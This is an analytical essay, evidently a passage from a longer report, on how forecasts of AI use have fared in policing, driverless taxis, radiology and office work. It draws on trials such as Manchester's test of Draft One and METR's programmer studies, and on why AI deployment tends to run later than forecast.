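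For comparison, Adams estimates that about 60% of major American agencies had body cameras by 2019 and about 95% have them now. It took roughly a decade for nearly all of them to adopt a fairly simple device. Adams expects AI tools to spread faster.

Drones are therefore bringing the AI100 forecast for 2030 closer to coming true. They are weaker evidence about artificial intelligence, because a police force can have a large drone programme in which people make all the important decisions.

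Civil-liberties groups object that a drone flying to one address can film gardens and windows along the way. Police reply that the drones respond to particular calls and don't patrol for crime, and Chula Vista publishes its flight paths. Arming drones is more controversial. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers to stop school shootings, and nine members of its ethics board resigned. The company paused the project.

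### Europol's picture of 2035

Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on robots, drones and other unmanned systems on 8 December 2025. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2025) summarises their potential uses in policing and their limitations, including short battery life. heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting* adds that Europol sees gaps in regulation and wants more transparency about how police use these systems.

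According to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*, the report's scenarios for 2035 include drone swarms and more drone use by organised crime. Police would often want to stop a criminal's drone without destroying it, because its data could show who was controlling it. In Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, criminals also hijack autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

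Van der Hoeven notes in *Europol Warns* that Europol presents these scenarios as plausible possibilities, not as a prediction. They can still help a police force decide what to train for, even if they never happen.

### Draft reports from body-camera audio

Axon launched Draft One, software that drafts police reports, in April 2024. After an incident, the software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. The software then sends the transcript, these details and a set of hidden instructions to a language model, which writes an account of what happened. At launch, the model was a version of GPT-4. An Oklahoma City sergeant whose reports usually took 30 to 45 minutes got a draft in eight seconds, according to Fortune (2024).

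The officer then has to read the draft, correct it and confirm that it is accurate. The software leaves gaps for details and can insert deliberate errors, to check that the officer is paying attention. It uses the sound but not the video. If a suspect says "I'm fine" while sweating and looking for a way out, the draft will include only the words, unless the officer described the rest aloud or adds it later.

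Axon advertised that Draft One cut the time spent writing reports by 82%, a figure that came from police in Fort Collins, Colorado. But KQED reported that writing a report in the same department took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a 65% reduction. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Adams was suspicious of the 82% figure because it relied on officers' own estimates. He still expected the software to save time. A Fort Collins sergeant also told Police Magazine that the drafts included statements that officers could easily have missed.

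### The trial in Manchester

In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues tested that expectation with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's computer recorded when officers opened and submitted each report, so the results didn't depend on anyone's impressions. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

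Over 755 reports, they found no statistically significant difference. The table shows their estimates, with 95% ranges worked out from the standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Difference with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes shorter | 107 shorter to 48 longer |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes longer | 4 shorter to 10 longer |
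| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes longer | 6 shorter to 10 longer |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | 0.4 minutes longer | 3 shorter to 4 longer |

The first row was the planned analysis, but it is too imprecise to show much by itself. A few reports took so long from opening to submission that they dominated the result. The other rows are more precise, but they leave out reports because of how long they took, which is what the software was supposed to change.

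The best estimate comes from another version of the analysis, which kept all 755 reports and used logarithms to reduce the influence of very long ones. The estimated change was about 2% less time, with a range from 20% less to 20% more. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a reduction of 82%, or even 65%, in completion time. It doesn't rule out a reduction of 10%, which would save five minutes on a typical report of just under an hour.

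Part of the explanation is that a police report contains much more than a narrative. Officers also have to enter separate records for every victim, witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and many already used templates for the narrative. If the narrative takes 20 minutes of a 55-minute report and the software halves that time, the whole report takes only 18% less time. Checking the draft can then use up the saving. Techdirt reports that officers spent significant time removing irrelevant material, fixing mistakes and adding facts the software had missed.

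About half of the officers who used Draft One thought it had saved them time. Adams warns police chiefs that staff may love a tool and sincerely praise its speed even when records show it saved no time. Manchester's police department decided not to buy Draft One. The quote for that product alone was about 11% of the department's annual budget after staff pay.

Other tests were also discouraging. Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because it didn't find significant time savings, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied a different tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. It took two or three minutes to draft witness statements from video calls with domestic abuse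 victims, but extra checks cancelled out some of the gains. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, quotes Adams's summary of the result as an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident.

The Hertfordshire statements also sounded academic and used words that witnesses wouldn't normally use, which is a problem because a statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words. The tool helped people who found writing difficult, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it.

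These were early products, and language models have improved a great deal since. A newer model should make fewer mistakes for officers to correct, and one that could process the video might record that the suspect was sweating. But better drafts won't save much time if officers still have to fill in all the other fields. The software would have to do the data entry too to get near Axon's figure.

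### Does the software write better reports?

Adams and colleagues later asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from the Manchester trial without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors couldn't tell the two kinds apart and gave both similar marks overall, but they rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

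That result is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers tested six qualities and found one clear difference, with a p-value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. With six tests, at least one is fairly likely to look significant by luck. The AI reports scored lower on all six, but the same people were rating the same reports, so those aren't six separate pieces of evidence. The supervisors also hadn't been at the incident, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed.

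The experiment's findings about supervision are more worrying. Supervisors rated the AI reports as less complete, which makes sense because the software works only from a transcript, but they approved about 22% of both kinds of report. A department that relies on sergeants to catch what the software leaves out may find this check weaker than it expected.

In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, said that it would not accept police narratives written with AI. One draft that prosecutors saw had placed an officer at a scene where the officer had never been, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. The ACLU worries that reading an AI draft could change what an officer remembers. Adams notes that an officer may have to testify in court a year later about a report that the officer didn't write.

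Axon replies that officers must check and approve every report, so they remain responsible for it. This is less reassuring because outsiders can't see what the officers changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says Axon designed Draft One so that nobody could meaningfully audit its use. California has since passed a law that requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft. The law doesn't require Axon to reveal its hidden instructions, although Adams argues that they affect a document that can help put someone in prison.

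Axon's chief executive has said that software could automate at least half of the police workload, but the forecast has no date and no way of measuring the workload. The 82% claim was specific enough to test. Manchester's officers had the tool within weeks of its launch, and it drafted their reports, but they did not gain the extra hours on patrol.

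## What became of the forecasts for driverless cars, radiology and office work?

Outside policing, the best-known forecasts of AI in everyday use were that cars would drive themselves, hospitals would have no radiologists and offices would have far fewer staff. Driverless taxis arrived several years late, and the largest American service now operates in 14 cities. Software could read some medical images about as soon as forecast, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Office workers adopted AI quickly, but it has barely changed employment or economic output so far.

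### What Musk, Ford and Lyft promised

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune that "we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years". Engineers grade self-driving from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but it may work only in certain areas or weather. A level 5 car can drive anywhere at any time. Electrek (2015) took Musk to mean level 4, but *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) described a car that could drive on any road in any conditions, which is level 5.

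Two months earlier, Musk had put fully autonomous cars about three years away. In the same talk, he suggested that people could judge whether AI was accelerating by checking whether their predicted dates were moving closer. His own date moved about ten months closer that autumn, but the change did not help predict when the cars would arrive.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015: "complete autonomy" | December 2017 | No company had a driverless service open to the public until 2020 |
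| Ford, August 2016: a high-volume level 4 vehicle in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016: autonomous cars give most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division that year |
| Lyft, September 2016: private car ownership "will all but end" in major US cities | 2025 | Most households in nearly all of these cities still owned a car |
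| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Ford's forecast is the easiest to grade. The press release in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) specifies the level of autonomy, the year, the kind of service, and a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Only "high-volume" is vague. The company was planning a test fleet of about 30 cars at the time, and Electrek thought Ford's date was in line with most of the industry.

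Lyft's forecast failed under both of its reported wordings, though one was easier to meet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016), John Zimmer, Lyft's president, expected most of the fleet to be autonomous within five years. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, he forecast that autonomous cars would provide most of the rides, which is easier to achieve because they can work all day. If each autonomous car gave 16 rides a day and each part-time driver gave four, autonomous cars could provide half the rides while making up only a fifth of the fleet. Lyft gave about 16 million rides a week in 2024, roughly 30 times as many as the largest American driverless service gives now.

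These companies weren't unusual. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, revisits 20 forecasts by industry executives that he had collected by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none came true. He grades strictly, though, and doesn't count a car as self-driving if it needs help from a remote human.

### Brooks's sceptical dates

Rodney Brooks published his own predicted dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are the earliest years in which he thought something could happen. The last column of the table shows how they hold up under a looser definition than his, one that includes cars that get remote help.

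| Driverless taxi milestone | Brooks: no earlier than | Grade if remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Wrong by a few months, if Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Wider services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
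| A service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |
| A service on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Too soon to grade |

A forecast of this kind can be wrong only if the event comes too soon, whereas Ford's forecast and most of the State of AI Report's predictions are wrong if it comes too late, so counting hits would be an unfair way to compare their records. Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall.

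His definition matters most for the 2032 forecast. In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks accepts that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he expected in 2032 or later. But he doesn't count it, because people behind the scenes help the cars. He rides with Waymo regularly, and also finds that it chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

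Six months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed the definition for his forecast about 50 cities. He now allows remote operators, but not a safety driver in either front seat. This makes his forecast easier to disprove, but he still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 during 2027.

Brooks didn't extend this concession to the 2032 forecast, where it would have counted against him. If the looser definition is applied to both forecasts, he was right about how slowly driverless taxis would spread and far too pessimistic about what they could do in one city. The same split between spread and capability appears in forecasts of AI more generally since 2020.

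### The people behind the cars

Brooks counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents answer calls from passengers. Remote operators look at a car's camera images and tell it what to do, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go to the car to close a door left open.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars requested help faster than staff could respond. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and cars waiting for a response blocked busy intersections. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

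If one remote worker can normally look after 20 cars, a fleet of 4,500 would need 225 people on duty instead of 4,500 drivers, which would still save most of the labour. But if half of the cars needed help within the same few minutes, each worker would have a queue of ten. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles, and he expects the rate to determine whether the business makes money.

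Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also objects to calling the cars autonomous and prefers "highly automated". The distinction matters for forecasts of costs or of how the cars will cope with an earthquake, but much less to a passenger who wants to get across town. Most of the promises from 2015 and 2016 were about such trips.

### Waymo in late 2026

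By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities. Some of these services began with a limited group of riders, but in October Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could use the ones in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

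The service is still concentrated in one state. Hubbard (2026) puts Waymo's California rides at about 357,000 a week in September, or around 70% of half a million, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 make a large safety record, but Americans drive that far in about 45 minutes.

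Waymo's safety record is good. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the cities where it operates. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, about three instead of 58.

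Waymo designed the comparison itself, so its assumptions matter. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records because people don't report every crash. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would fall to 74%, which is still large. Waymo also adjusts for its cars driving more in some parts of a city than in others. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

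The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of their injury crashes. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven several years ago may be a poor guide to the cars now on the road.

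The human figures also leave out freeways, where three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, and had gradually resumed the rides from late July.

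Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported two recalls later that month. One was for driving in closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and one still had no fix at the end of November. The recall documents list 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo had also issued a recall earlier in the year after cars drove past ramp-closure signs.

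Eleven incidents without an injury don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. But Waymo's record on city streets doesn't resolve California's concern, because a car that is very good at avoiding other cars can still fail to recognize a closed lane. The state also had reason to be strict, since the corrections Waymo made after May hadn't worked.

### How late were driverless cars?

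Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. If "complete autonomy" means level 4 in one area, with remote help, it took nearly five years rather than the two Musk expected, so progress was about 0.4 times as fast as he forecast. The service wasn't Tesla's, though, and Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that Tesla's taxis still had a human in the car or following close behind.

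Ford expected large numbers of vehicles in commercial service by 2021. Waymo had about 1,500 in May 2025 and three times as many in November 2026. Depending on which of these fleet sizes counts as "high-volume", the industry was three to five years late and progressed at a little over half the pace Ford forecast. A car that can drive anywhere, in any weather and without remote help still doesn't exist, nine years after the date Musk gave.

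Driverless taxis arrived roughly three to five years later than forecast. The forecast that they would replace private cars missed by much more, and there is no foreseeable date for that.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the most famous forecast about AI in medicine. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021 and the ten-year one in 2026.

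The forecast about test results did rather well. A year later, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2017) at Stanford University presented CheXNet, a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared it with four radiologists on 420 images, using a score that rises with cases found and falls with false alarms. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low because the readers often disagreed, and the test had no independent way to establish who had pneumonia.

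A stronger result followed in 2020, when McKinney and colleagues at Google and several hospitals tested a program on mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they knew. On the American images, it missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read them. The result came within Hinton's five years, but it covered only one disease and one kind of image.

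Zech and colleagues (2018) trained programs to detect pneumonia and found that they often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. The programs could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another, a program can score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

The best evidence from routine care is a Swedish trial called MASAI, with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software rated the risk of each image, and two radiologists read only those with the highest risk, while one read the rest. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in this group than in the group with standard readings, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appear between screenings are often ones that screening missed, and results published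 in 2026 showed that they were no more common in the AI group.

So AI can greatly reduce the time radiologists spend on a particular task, but a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. Software that works alone is rare, although Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, got European approval in 2022 for a program that reports on healthy-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist.

### More radiologists, and better paid

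Demand for radiologists has grown since Hinton's forecast. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025). Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015, and vacancy rates were at record highs. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the health service had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024, and expected the gap to reach 39% by 2029.

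The United States had about 37,500 radiologists in 2023. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute expect that number to grow by about a quarter by 2055, even if training places stay the same. They expect demand for scans to grow by a similar amount, so the shortage may persist.

If American hospitals had stopped taking on trainee radiologists in 2017, as Hinton advised, they would have lost the graduating classes of 2022 through 2026, because training takes five years after medical school. Those five classes, of about 1,100 people each, add up to 5,500 radiologists, or roughly 15% of the workforce. Hospitals that already struggle to fill posts would have had to delay many more scans.

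Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only about image analysis, and believed he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### The parts of the job that no benchmark included

CheXNet assessed whether a single chest X-ray showed pneumonia. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray also has to notice a broken rib, a badly placed tube or a small tumour that nobody asked about. A hospital could buy separate programs for many of these problems, but then somebody would have to reconcile their results. Older scans matter too, because a shadow on the lung that hasn't changed in six years is usually less worrying than one that appeared last month.

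Radiologists spend much of their time on tasks other than reading images. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) observed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. The radiologists also decided which scan a patient needed, supervised staff, taught, discussed cases with other doctors and carried out procedures such as guiding a needle to a tumour.

If software took over all of the interpretation and nobody needed to check it, the remaining work would take 64% of radiologists' current working time, so each could handle about 1.56 times as many patients. If the number of scans also rose by 56%, perhaps because faster results encouraged doctors to order more, a hospital would need as many radiologists as before. With a smaller rise, it would need fewer, so jobs could still be lost. The number of jobs can't be predicted just from a program's beating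 radiologists on a test, because it also depends on radiologists' other work and the demand for scans.

The test also did not cover legal responsibility. If a program misses a cancer, the patient may want to sue, and a hospital with no radiologist's signature on the report would need to know who is liable.

### What the 47% was about

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. This is the most quoted figure on AI and jobs, and news reports often treated it as a forecast that nearly half of jobs would disappear.

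Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford University, where machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation automatable if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on the labels, using nine features that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk and employed 47% of workers.

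The result is a loosely dated capability forecast. Frey and Osborne thought that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", or between 2023 and 2033. They didn't estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. That depends on wages, regulation and whether customers accept a machine, all of which they left out. American employers added more than 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2025, but this doesn't refute a claim about what machines could do.

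A fairer criticism is that the study treats an occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers reported, which vary a lot even among people with the same job title. They estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

The ranking of occupations also looks wrong in places. The model gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable and taxi drivers 89%, but writers and software application developers only about 4% each. Language models became good at writing and programming earlier than at most physical work. Police patrol officers got about 10%, which still looks reasonable for patrolling but not for paperwork.

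### Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei gave a much more specific warning in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. This is an effect forecast with a range from May 2026 to May 2030. The early end has passed without anything on that scale. The forecast is also hard to grade because Amodei said "could" without giving a probability.

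There was already evidence of smaller changes among young workers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. Companies may have stopped hiring juniors because AI could do their tasks, but technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen. The researchers tried to allow for shocks to particular firms, but payroll records alone can't show why a manager didn't hire.

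In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Using data up to 2024, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average changes larger than about 1%. The study is good evidence about people who already had jobs, but it wouldn't detect graduates who couldn't find work.

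### METR's trials with programmers

AI has improved faster at programming than at any other office work, so a benefit should appear there first. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects that they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and AI researchers expected a larger cut.

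Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged its effect by even more than the police officers in Manchester who praised Draft One. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and checking and correcting code took time. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, so they also knew many things about the code that nobody had written down.

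The trial tested early-2025 tools on programmers who already knew their own projects well. It is not evidence that AI slows down programmers in general, and METR warned against reading it that way.

METR published results with newer tools in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

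The reason was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Suppose a programmer has one task on which AI would save 80% of the time and another on which it would save 5%. If she keeps the first out of the trial, METR measures only the 5% saving. METR therefore decided to change the trial's design. It later used different methods to estimate that Anthropic's research was progressing at about twice the historical rate, but that estimate applies to a company with unusually good access to AI.

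### From quicker tasks to a larger economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated that building data centres had raised American gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or a little under $100 billion a year. Adding the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up brought the total to about 0.6%. The first figure is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that buys foreign equipment, the project directly adds only $3 billion to American GDP.

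Both of Furman's figures measure the effects of building and investing in AI. A data centre adds to GDP during construction even if nobody ever uses it. The forecasts about office work are about what people produce with AI, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

A rough calculation shows why AI's effect on productivity could be hard to see. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks took as long as others and AI cut the time for each by 20%, it would save about 1.1% of all working time. Workers would spend some of that time checking the AI's output and some on longer breaks. A gain of less than 1% spread over several years is hard to separate from ordinary changes in productivity.

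Most forecasters correctly expected such small effects. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". He also forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, and thinks this may still be on track. If the time saved on each task rises as well, the effect will become easier to measure.

### Comparing the three

| | Capability | Deployment | Effect |
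|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Nearly three years later than Musk forecast, on a generous definition | Thousands of taxis, three to five years later than Ford forecast | Fewer injuries per mile on city streets, but little change in car ownership |
| Radiology | On time for some single diseases, but not for the whole job | Well-tested as an aid, rare without a radiologist | More training places and higher pay, the opposite of what Hinton's advice implied |
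| Office work | Mostly earlier than forecasters expected | Slightly ahead of forecasts at the end of 2025 | Small, as most forecasters expected; Amodei's range runs to 2030 |

The delay came at a different stage in each case. A driverless taxi has to be very reliable before it carries passengers, so developers spent years on problems that customers never saw. Once the cars worked, each ride replaced a human driver's work almost completely. A chatbot can spread through an office while it still makes frequent mistakes, because somebody checks what it writes. A forecaster can therefore learn much less about how many jobs a chatbot will replace from its early users than from the same number of driverless taxis.

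## Why do forecasts of AI in use tend to run early?

Driverless taxis, radiology software and police tools ran late for different reasons, most of which fall into four groups. The system may make too many mistakes to work without supervision. The organisation that buys it may have to change its working practices. A court, a regulator or a budget committee may have to approve it. Some dates were too early from the start because of how forecasters reason and what they gain from an early date. Better models shorten some of these delays and hardly affect others, so a forecaster needs to know what is causing a delay.

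### Small errors add up

Suppose an AI system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in the task | Right 99% of the time per step | Right 99.9% of the time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A demonstration is usually close to the top row, because the presenter chooses a short task and can rehearse it. Someone who watches each system once will probably see both succeed, and can't tell that one would fail most 100-step tasks. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Rodney Brooks advises people to "just laugh" when someone has a laboratory demo that barely works, with students looking after it behind the scenes, and says it will change the world in two years.

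The same arithmetic seems to describe real AI systems fairly well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An AI's 50% time horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for a stricter success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5).

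The table applies this rule to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about where the best models stood in November 2026. The last two columns give the wait until the stricter horizon also reaches 40 hours. One is based on a doubling time of seven months, the figure in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for 2019 to 2025, and the other on the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success rate needed | Longest task | Wait at the old rate | Wait at the recent rate |
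|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

By this rule, an employer who needs 99% success can hand over tasks that take about half an hour, even though the headline figure is a week. Each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, used to take about two years. It takes about one year if horizons grow tenfold a year, the pace given in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which also predicts that this pace will slow.

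These figures are rough. Naam's reconstruction put the test-based 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September, about twice what the rule gives here. The 99% row is harder to check, because it takes hundreds of attempts to tell a 99% success rate from a 97% one.

The rule also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same throughout a task. People seem to do better on long tasks than this assumption predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, a 12-hour task would be eight half-lives long and they would succeed 0.4% of the time, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error.) People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, or the average may mix strong workers with weak ones.

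Some AI agents do worse on long tasks than simple compounding of errors would predict. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from an error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model finished 22% of long tasks, when simple compounding predicted 33%. But on average, the ten models in that study finished 76% of short tasks and about 51% of tasks roughly four times as long, where compounding would give about 34%. So it isn't clear that errors usually compound faster than in the simple calculation.

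How failures are distributed also matters. Imagine two office assistants that each complete 80% of requests. One always fails at the same two of ten kinds of request, so a manager can send those to a person. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on each task. The predictable assistant scores 1 and the random one 0.36. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, measured by this score and several others.

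### Why the last errors take longest

Developers fix common problems early because they see them every day. The remaining problems are rare, so developers find them slowly. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month will meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once every ten months. Confirming that the problem is gone takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, the fleet would have to drive about three million miles without one, which would take two and a half years.

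In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars needed more than two decades. A self-driving car company can't simply send out a thousand times as many cars to speed up the learning, because the early versions might hurt people.

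Their essay also describes a hospital tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had made.

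If unreliability limits a system's use, that use should grow soon after the error rate falls, even if budgets, laws and working practices stay the same. Live facial recognition in British policing partly fits this pattern. Its use spread after false alerts became much rarer, but a court had also made the police change their policies.

### Factories built around a steam engine

Even a reliable technology may be of little use to an organisation designed around an older one. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. But in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

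In a 1990 article, the economist Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with electric motors but kept the shafts, so they gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest.

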